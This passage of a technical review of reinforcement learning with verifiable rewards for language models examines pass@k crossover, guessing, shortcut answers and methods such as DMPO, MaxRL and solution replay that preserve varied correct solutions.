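Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a similar check for mathematics. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one answer has both the right result and valid reasoning. An 8B language model judged each answer's reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO on about 17,000 problems.

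With ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up with the trained one, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the untrained model could already solve most of these problems with valid reasoning. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

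The AIME result is good evidence that lucky guesses can produce a misleading crossover, but it depends on an imperfect judge. A judge that occasionally accepts faulty reasoning will wrongly credit a model more often as the number of samples grows, just as an answer checker does. It may also reject valid reasoning if the untrained model writes in an unfamiliar style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the rejected solutions by hand and found that they did contain critical errors.

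Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing by reading the models' reasoning on AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model gave at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. These samples are too small to determine how much guessing contributes to the crossover.

Guessing is a less likely explanation for code, because a program has to pass a set of tests, but the results for code also conflict. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the starting models overtook the trained ones. Wen and colleagues, however, found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model with up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Across Wu and colleagues' wider set of tasks, the same trained model lost twice as many problems as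 it gained. Reinforcement learning can therefore expand the range of problems a model solves in one area while shrinking its range overall.

According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before models could explore much. Longer training lowered pass@256 in the experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, but these runs used only mathematics and lacked ProRL's periodic resets. ProRL did better outside mathematics, where its second version gained 39 problems, compared with 9 in mathematics, but still lost 113.

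### Research ideas that became simpler

On an open-ended task, the best result can matter more than the average one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an attempt to train language models to propose AI research ideas. A program turned each idea into code and ran it, and the result determined the reward. An appendix to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment.

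The model worked on two tasks. In one, it proposed ways to improve GRPO training, and the reward was the resulting accuracy. In the other, it proposed ways to train a small language model from scratch, and the reward was one divided by the validation loss, so a lower loss earned a higher reward. An idea that failed to run earned zero on either task. Average reward rose during training, but the best reward in each round didn't.

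*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system with the same outcome. More than 90% of its ideas ran successfully, but they had become simpler and less varied. Ideas that came with longer reasoning ran successfully less often.

The reward may have favoured these simple ideas directly. In an invented example, a simple idea with a loss of 3.3 earns a reward of 1/3.3 = 0.303 if it runs, and a better but more complex idea with a loss of 3.2 earns 0.313. If the simple idea runs 90% of the time, the complex one runs 70% of the time, and failed runs earn nothing, their expected rewards are 0.27 and 0.22. Even a perfect optimiser would choose the simple idea, because its higher chance of running outweighs the complex idea's slightly higher reward. This differs from mode collapse among equally good answers, which all earn the same reward.

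Two attempted fixes had little success. Adding a reward for length stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but total reward no longer rose. The other fix penalised ideas that shared many words with those from the previous round. Performance generally improved, but not much more than it did without the penalty. Rewording an old idea can also be enough to avoid this penalty.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* instead favours improving the program that implements the ideas. If complex ideas ran more reliably, they would receive higher rewards on average, and the model would have one less reason to avoid them. The feedback from sampling could still narrow the range of ideas.

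### Shortcuts

Alam and Rastogi also tested whether training improved the method behind an answer, using the longest increasing subsequence problem. The task is to find the longest series of rising numbers in a list without changing their order. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest such series is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is its length, 3.

When the reward depended only on this length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only a short answer. Its most common answer was the right length more often than the untrained model's, but the model was worse at giving the correct series. Even with 256 samples, its pass@k was hardly higher than the accuracy of its most common answer, so more attempts added little. This is a clear sign that the model had stopped exploring alternatives.

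The choice of reward was largely responsible. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the series itself, the most common series was correct on 40% to 42% of the problems, up from about 8%. On the scheduling task, the same change raised the figure from 34% with the number-only reward to more than 70%.

The trained models produced better schedules, but even a correct schedule is poor evidence that a model followed the standard method, which is to sort the activities by finishing time and then repeatedly take the next one that fits. The models often began with a list that looked sorted, but it was exactly right in only about 2% of cases. A partly wrong list can still lead to the best schedule, so these errors don't prove that the models ignored the list.

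These experiments show that rewarding the final number can lead a model to give up the reasoning that would let it search for a solution. They can't show a loss of alternative solutions, because each problem has only one best solution.

### Search within a single answer

A reasoning model can also explore within one long answer by trying an approach, rejecting it and starting another. Pass@k doesn't measure this directly, because it depends only on whether the final answers are correct. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) examined how several leading models of the time searched for solutions. They found invalid steps, repeated exploration of the same possibilities and conclusions that the preceding work didn't support. The models could appear competent on simple tasks but did much worse on more complex ones.

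A calculation shows why unsystematic search can have this effect. If a model overlooks the right continuation 10% of the time at each step, it stays on the right path 59% of the time over five steps but only 12% over twenty. Unsystematic search also wastes effort on repetition, since someone who picks at random from 100 possibilities sees only about 63 different ones in 100 tries, while a systematic search would cover them all.

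Finding these faults in a trained model doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused them, because the starting model may already search poorly. Training may even improve its search while leaving it far from systematic. In the scheduling experiment, for example, the untrained model sorted the activities correctly only 0.1% of the time, so the fault was there before training. The loss of written reasoning on the subsequence task, by contrast, appeared during training with the answer-only reward.

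To find out whether training reduces search within an answer, researchers would need to give a model the same problems and token limit before and after training. They could then count how many different approaches each version tries, how often it returns to one it has rejected, and how often it abandons one that would have worked. Puzzles such as Countdown would suit this test because a program can check every partial calculation and list the solutions that are still possible.

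## Which changes to training preserve more solutions?

Ordinary RLVR reinforces a correct solution only when the model samples it, and every correct solution earns the same reward. Some proposed remedies change the reward or the way an update divides credit among the sampled answers. Others keep old solutions in training after the model has stopped producing them, or keep the model close to its starting point. Researchers have tested most of these methods by measuring success rate or solution quality, and only a few by counting solutions.

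### Rewarding quality instead of validity

In *Forge*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten text optimisation tasks with a graded reward. An answer gets +1 if its format is right and −1 if it is wrong. A valid solution also gets its quality ratio added to the reward, while an invalid one loses 1.5. A well-formatted, valid solution with a ratio of 0.6 therefore scores 1.6, and a well-formatted but invalid one scores −0.5.

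They compared this reward with two simpler ones, using GRPO and the same progression from easy to hard problems:

| Reward | SR | QR | QR divided by SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 29.6% | 14.6% | 0.49 |
| Validity only | 86.6% | 17.8% | 0.21 |
| No comparison with the solver | 76.2% | 25.6% | 0.34 |
| Quality ratio | 93.1% | 46.6% | 0.50 |

The model trained on validity alone learned to give valid answers, but their average quality was less than half the untrained model's. A shift towards harder problems could explain part of the drop but can't easily explain all of it, because the model trained on the quality ratio solved even more problems and gave much better valid answers. Without the progression from easy to hard problems, the graded reward still gave a QR of 37.4%, about twice the figure for the validity reward.

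A graded reward helps because it distinguishes between valid answers. Suppose seven of eight sampled tours have a ratio of 0.6 and one has a ratio of 0.9. If the reward depends only on validity, the group gives no learning signal. With the graded reward, GRPO gives the better tour an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same advantages as if the better tour were the only success in the group.

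All valid colourings in ModeBench are equally good, however, so a graded reward would treat them just as a binary one does. A graded reward can also speed up the loss of nearly equal solutions. If seven tours have a ratio of 0.99 and one has a ratio of 1.00, dividing by the standard deviation again gives advantages of −0.38 for the seven and +2.65 for the one, although a user might be happy with any of the eight.

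Li and colleagues did not count distinct solutions in *Forge*, and QR can rise for reasons unrelated to variety. For example, adding mathematics problems to the training data raised QR to 51.3%.

They also trained a copy of the model to imitate 10,000 answers from a much larger one. Only 56.8% of its answers were valid, but their conditional quality was 0.76. On the graph tasks, it had a higher QR than the GRPO model (29.3% against 27.8%) with fewer than half as many valid answers, so its valid answers were better on average. A 7B model can therefore produce good solutions that reinforcement learning with a graded reward did not find. However, the imitating model's scores on benchmarks in other subjects fell by 12 points on average.

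### Matching a target distribution with DMPO

DMPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, adds a second term to GRPO's loss. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers and compute the reward $r_i$ of each.
2. Convert the rewards into target shares with the Boltzmann formula, applied only to this group: $p_i = e^{r_i/\alpha} / \sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}$.
3. Average the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens to get $\phi_i$, and convert these averages into the policy's shares: $q_i = e^{\phi_i} / \sum_j e^{\phi_j}$.
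4. Add the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The temperature $\alpha$ largely determines what the extra term does. For a group of three answers:

| | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | +0.86 | +0.54 | −1.40 |
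| Target share at temperature 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Target share at temperature 1/15 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The policy's own shares will usually be close to one third each, because sampled text consists mostly of likely tokens. For example, answers with average token probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 have shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. At a temperature of 1, the extra term pushes both good answers up slightly. At a temperature of 1/15, it pushes the best answer up and the second-best down, since 0.18 is less than a third.

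GRPO alone pushes the best answer in this example about 1.6 times as hard as the second-best. If the GRPO loss is averaged over tokens and the policy's shares are even, adding the DMPO term with a weight of 2 and a temperature of 1/15 raises that ratio to about 4.5. At these settings, the term mainly strengthens the push toward the best answer.

These are the settings that the appendix to *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives for the experiments. The main text recommends a temperature of 0.8 to 1.2 and a weight of 0.3 to 0.7, but none of the published tests uses values in those ranges. The tests on MM-NP-Bench, all with a weight of 2, gave these results:

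| Temperature | Target shares for rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | SR | QR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.61, 0.37, 0.02 | 58.1% | 42.0% |
| 1/10 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 62.6% | 43.2% |
| 1/15 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00 | 61.9% | 43.1% |
| 1/20 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 55.6% | 38.2% |

GRPO scored 55.7% and 38.4%, so the sharpest target did not improve on it. Reducing the weight from 2 to 1 at a temperature of 1/15 lowered QR to 40.0%.

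DMPO is better suited to ties because it gives answers with equal rewards equal targets at any temperature. The extra term therefore raises the probability of a correct answer whose tokens are less likely than those of the others, but only if that answer is in the group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a group contains no valid answer, matching shares within it can't lead the model to one. They suggest that replaying old answers may help.

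Equal shares also don't mean equal chances of being sampled, because the policy's shares use the average token probability instead of the probability of the whole answer. If two answers both have an average token probability of 0.95, one with 300 tokens is about 170 times as likely as one with 400. The gap is far larger when rewards are unequal. To match target shares of 0.82 and 0.18 exactly, two 400-token answers would need probabilities that differ by a factor of about $10^{261}$. These examples disprove the paper's proposition that a perfect match makes the policy sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. In practice, the GRPO loss and the limited weight keep training far from such a match.

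The squared error weakens the method further because it multiplies the correction by $q_i$, so the correction shrinks as an answer becomes rarer, which is when a large correction is most useful. Li and colleagues chose it over forward KL because they feared that forward KL's gradients could become arbitrarily large, but forward KL's push on an answer's $\phi_i$ is $p_i - q_i$, which can't exceed 1. For a target with two equal shares and a policy that gives them 99% and 1%, the push on the rarer answer is 0.01 under the squared error, compared with 0.49 under forward KL and 0.045 under reverse KL. Because the method averages over tokens, the shares rarely become this uneven, which probably limits the harm.

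Two ablations also raise doubts about the explanation. With the matching term alone and no GRPO loss, QR was 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, in place of the squared error, it was 38.6%. Matching the distribution therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce the gain. (The table of ablations in the paper makes the gap in SR look enormous because it gives the full method's scores on the text benchmark next to the other scores on the picture benchmark.)

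Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems. DMPO averaged 44.5% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO, and scored higher on all six. They suggest that preserving several approaches helped, but they report only the accuracy of single answers, not pass@k or the number of approaches, so the result does not establish whether variety caused the improvement. Each training step took about 15% longer than with GRPO.

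### Evening out the correct answers

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, by Lochab and colleagues, introduces UCPO, which penalises uneven probabilities among the correct answers in a group. The penalty shifts some of the advantage from likely correct answers to unlikely ones. If a group has two correct answers with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, their shares of their combined probability are 75% and 25%, and the penalty pushes both shares towards 50%.

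UCPO evens out the shares of individual answers, so a solution mode with more wordings still gets a larger share. For example, if a group contains four wordings of one colouring and one wording of another, giving the five answers equal shares leaves the first colouring with 80%. GAPO avoids this by weighting each correct answer according to how often its mode occurs in the group, but it needs a rule that identifies the modes.

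d'Aliberti and colleagues tested both methods on ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B and five random seeds. UCPO changed the average PCMD by less than 0.01 relative to Dr. GRPO. GAPO raised it by 0.225, mostly through gains of 0.34 on Countdown and 0.65 on PantryPlan. Its gain on PantryPlan was larger than that of their own method. The untrained model gives very varied answers on this task, so its groups contained many modes for GAPO to balance. They used standard settings for the competing methods instead of tuning them for the benchmark, and the answers are very short. UCPO's result is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on long mathematical solutions.

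FlowRL also aims at a Boltzmann distribution, but over all possible answers instead of one group. The normalising constant $Z$ then sums over too many texts to compute, so FlowRL trains the model to estimate it. Its target gives tied answers equal probability, but Li and colleagues argue that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it minimises reverse KL. In their tests on MM-NP-Bench, FlowRL had an SR of 58.6% and a QR of 38.9%, slightly above GRPO's scores. In mathematics, its average accuracy was 40.2%, lower than GRPO's. Li and colleagues didn't count FlowRL's solutions either.

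### Objectives over several samples

Instead of rewarding each answer separately, training can reward a group if at least one of its answers is correct, which optimises pass@k. MaxRL combines pass@k for many values of $k$. Its full objective is the logarithm of the success probability $P$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla P}{P} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

A group of $G$ answers gives the first $G-1$ terms of this sum.

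All of these objectives push in the direction of $\nabla P$ on any given problem and differ only in how hard they push. The table shows the multiplier for groups of 16 answers with Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, and for the exact gradient of pass@8:

| Probability of success | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 1.1 | less than 0.000001 |

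MaxRL and pass@k training shift training weight from easy problems to hard ones, and training only on unsolved problems does this more extremely. This can keep a model able to solve more problems. It doesn't directly preserve a problem's second-most-common solution, because $\nabla P$, the gradient of the success rate, favours whichever correct solution is already most likely.

The measurements fit this distinction. In mathematics, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 32 answers to each problem. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 fell from 87.5% before training to 76.7% with Dr. GRPO but only to 85.0% with MaxRL. MaxRL had no such advantage on the harder AIME problems, and they did only one training run with MaxRL. On ModeBench, MaxRL's average PCMD was only about 0.02 higher than Dr. GRPO's.

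Novelty bonuses reward some answers to a problem more than others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* proposes extra reward for final answers that have rarely appeared. When a problem has only one correct number, such a bonus can make the wrong answers more varied but can't distinguish between two correct methods that reach it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a version based on solution modes, which they call Semantic-MaxEnt. It keeps a count of the modes found so far and raises the advantage of correct answers from rare modes by up to 0.1. This also changed average PCMD by less than 0.01. The bonus is small, and a mode that never appears in the group can't receive it.

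Another method, SetPO, rewards each answer for how much it adds to the variety of meanings in its group. It raised average PCMD by 0.066, with most of the gain coming from PantryPlan. It also raised pass@8 on the Python task from 34% to 83%, so a method designed for variety can improve success even where it adds few solutions.

### Replaying stored solutions

The methods that work within a group can't directly reinforce a solution missing from it. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this limit by storing solutions. For each training problem, the program keeps a buffer of up to 16 modes and saves only the first correct answer the model produces in each mode.

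At every update, the program also takes the next problem with a non-empty buffer and trains the model to reproduce all the answers stored for it. For a buffer $B$, the replay loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

where $e_c$ is the stored answer for mode $c$ and $|e_c|$ its length in tokens. A mode found once counts as much as a mode found a thousand times. The loss has a small weight, equal to a tenth of what one success in an otherwise unsuccessful group would contribute. The method can be added to any RLVR algorithm. With Dr. GRPO it is called Re:Dr, and with MaxRL it is called Re:Max.

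In the simple model with one logit per solution, replay changes the logit of each of $k$ stored solutions in proportion to $1/k - \pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the solution's current probability. If two stored solutions have probabilities of 95% and 1%, this term is −0.45 for the common one and +0.49 for the rare one, whether or not the rare one appears among the new samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a lower bound that keeps a stored solution's probability above zero in this model. With their settings and two stored solutions, the bound is at best about $10^{-139}$, which is too small to matter in practice, so the evidence for replay comes from the experiments.

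These averages over the five ModeBench tasks, all for Qwen2.5-0.5B, separate the parts of the method:

| Training | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| With replay of past successes in proportion to their frequency (RLEP) | 0.583 | 0.133 |
| With replay of one stored solution per problem | 0.707 | 0.218 |
| With replay of every stored mode equally (Re:Dr) | 0.796 | 0.372 |

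(Another part of the paper gives Re:Dr a pass@8 of 0.748, which would still be the highest.)

More than half of the gain in PCMD remained when the buffer held a single solution per problem. The simple model doesn't predict this, because rehearsing one solution should strengthen it at the expense of the rest. One possible reason is that the stored solutions differ from problem to problem, which could stop the language model from adopting the same approach for all of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

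RLEP also reduces the weight of replay as the model learns to solve a problem, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of equal weighting. A cleaner test changed only the weights within the replay method, comparing equal weights with weights based on how often the model had found each stored mode. Equal weights gave 0.32 more solutions beyond the first among eight answers, and about 0.6 more on graph colouring. The average effect on pass@8 was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

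Both replay methods had higher average pass@8 and PCMD than all eight methods they were compared with, which included GRPO, MaxRL, UCPO, GAPO and SetPO. Re:Dr's PCMD was 0.71 on graph colouring, equivalent to about 3.5 equally common colourings, but only 0.11 on the Python task and 0.02 on MathIR. On MathIR, replay made the model much more successful but left it with one solution per problem.

Of the three main models, the largest gained less variety from replay than the smallest. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised PCMD by 0.29 for the 0.5B model, 0.27 for the 1B model and 0.13 for the 3B model. With MaxRL, the increases were 0.30, 0.05 and 0.09, in the same order. In single runs with a 7B model, replay raised PCMD from 0.06 to 0.35 on graph colouring and from almost zero to 0.14 on Countdown, but on PantryPlan it fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35.

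Having several solutions is useful when the problem changes. To test this, d'Aliberti and colleagues took correct answers from each model, then removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient. With four correct answers, Re:Dr was more likely than Dr. GRPO to have one that still worked, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring, 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, and only 0.1 points on MathIR. On Countdown, Re:Max had no real advantage over MaxRL when one option was removed, and did about 5 points worse when two were removed at once.

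Replay also helped in mathematics, where the checker tests only the final number, so the buffer can hold only one solution per problem. Re:Dr had a higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO on all six benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, pass@32 was 62.8% before training, 54.6% after Dr. GRPO and 62.0% after Re:Dr. Re:Dr's single answers were also more accurate. These gains are in problems solved, not in solutions per problem. Adding replay to MaxRL changed little.

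Replay adds little computation, because scoring a stored answer takes much less than generating a new one. It increased total running time by 1.1% in the 0.5B experiments, and the largest buffers took up 444 kilobytes on average. Extending ordinary training from eight passes to twelve took 45% longer and restored almost no variety.

The method's main requirement is a program that recognises solution modes, which most tasks lack. It also can't store a solution that the model never samples. In a trial that trained on eight human-written programming problems, replay raised the share of correct answers during training by 1.4 percentage points. d'Aliberti and colleagues report no gain in distinct solutions from that trial.

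### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty needs no stored solutions and no rule for recognising modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues added one to Dr. GRPO for the 0.5B model, with six strengths from $\beta = 0.001$ to 0.3. At the strongest setting, the results on two tasks were nearly opposite:

| Task | Method | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.825 | 0.931 |
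| PantryPlan | Re:Dr | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Re:Dr | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the penalty was better on both measures. But much of the starting model's variety on this task may have come from guessing, which the penalty would also preserve. On MathIR, the penalty kept a little more variety but lost most of the successes. On graph colouring, the penalty did not match replay's combination of success and variety at any strength.

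A penalty strong enough to match replay's variety gave a lower average pass@8 than replay on the three tasks where the starting model's PCMD could be measured. The penalty can keep only the variety the model started with, whereas replay can also keep solutions the model discovers during training. The penalty also requires a copy of the starting model, which takes up about 1 to 6 gigabytes for the three main models.

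Raising entropy is an even less direct way to preserve solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned Dr. GRPO separately for each task, a small entropy bonus gave the best pass@8 on Countdown and MathIR. Pass@8 rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on Countdown and from 0.46 to 0.49 on MathIR. They don't report whether the bonus added solutions on these tasks. In Lochab and colleagues' mathematics experiments, an entropy bonus made correct solutions less varied.

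Clip-Cov slows the loss of entropy by restricting updates on the tokens that contribute most to it. In tests by Li and colleagues, it matched GRPO's QR on MM-NP-Bench, slightly exceeded it on the text benchmark, and had almost the same accuracy in mathematics. Those scores don't measure how varied its solutions were.

A lower learning rate helped a little. At a quarter of the usual rate, Dr. GRPO's PCMD reached 0.06 on graph colouring and 0.08 on PantryPlan, compared with almost zero at the usual rate. Replay still scored far higher on both tasks.

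### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues compared DMPO with FlowRL, Clip-Cov and two kinds of pass@k training on success, quality and accuracy, but did not count solutions. Only the ModeBench experiments counted solutions for a range of methods, and they used small models and short answers. A dash in the table means the experiments described here did not measure the quantity or did not report it separately.

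| Method | Success of single answers | Quality ratio | pass@k | Distinct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-graded reward | higher than with a validity reward | much higher | – | – |
| DMPO | higher in mathematics and on picture problems | higher | slightly higher on picture problems | – |
| FlowRL | higher on picture problems, lower in mathematics | about the same | – | – |
| pass@k training | about the same or higher | lower | – | – |
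| MaxRL | higher on MATH-500 | – | higher on some mathematics benchmarks | almost no change |
| UCPO and Semantic-MaxEnt | – | – | no consistent gain | almost no change |
| GAPO | – | – | no consistent gain | more on Countdown and PantryPlan |
| SetPO | – | – | much higher on Python | more on PantryPlan |
| Replay of stored modes | higher | – | higher | more on most tasks, but not on MathIR |
| Strong KL penalty | – | – | much lower than replay on MathIR | more where the starting model was varied |
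| Entropy bonus | – | – | higher on two tasks | less varied equations in mathematics |
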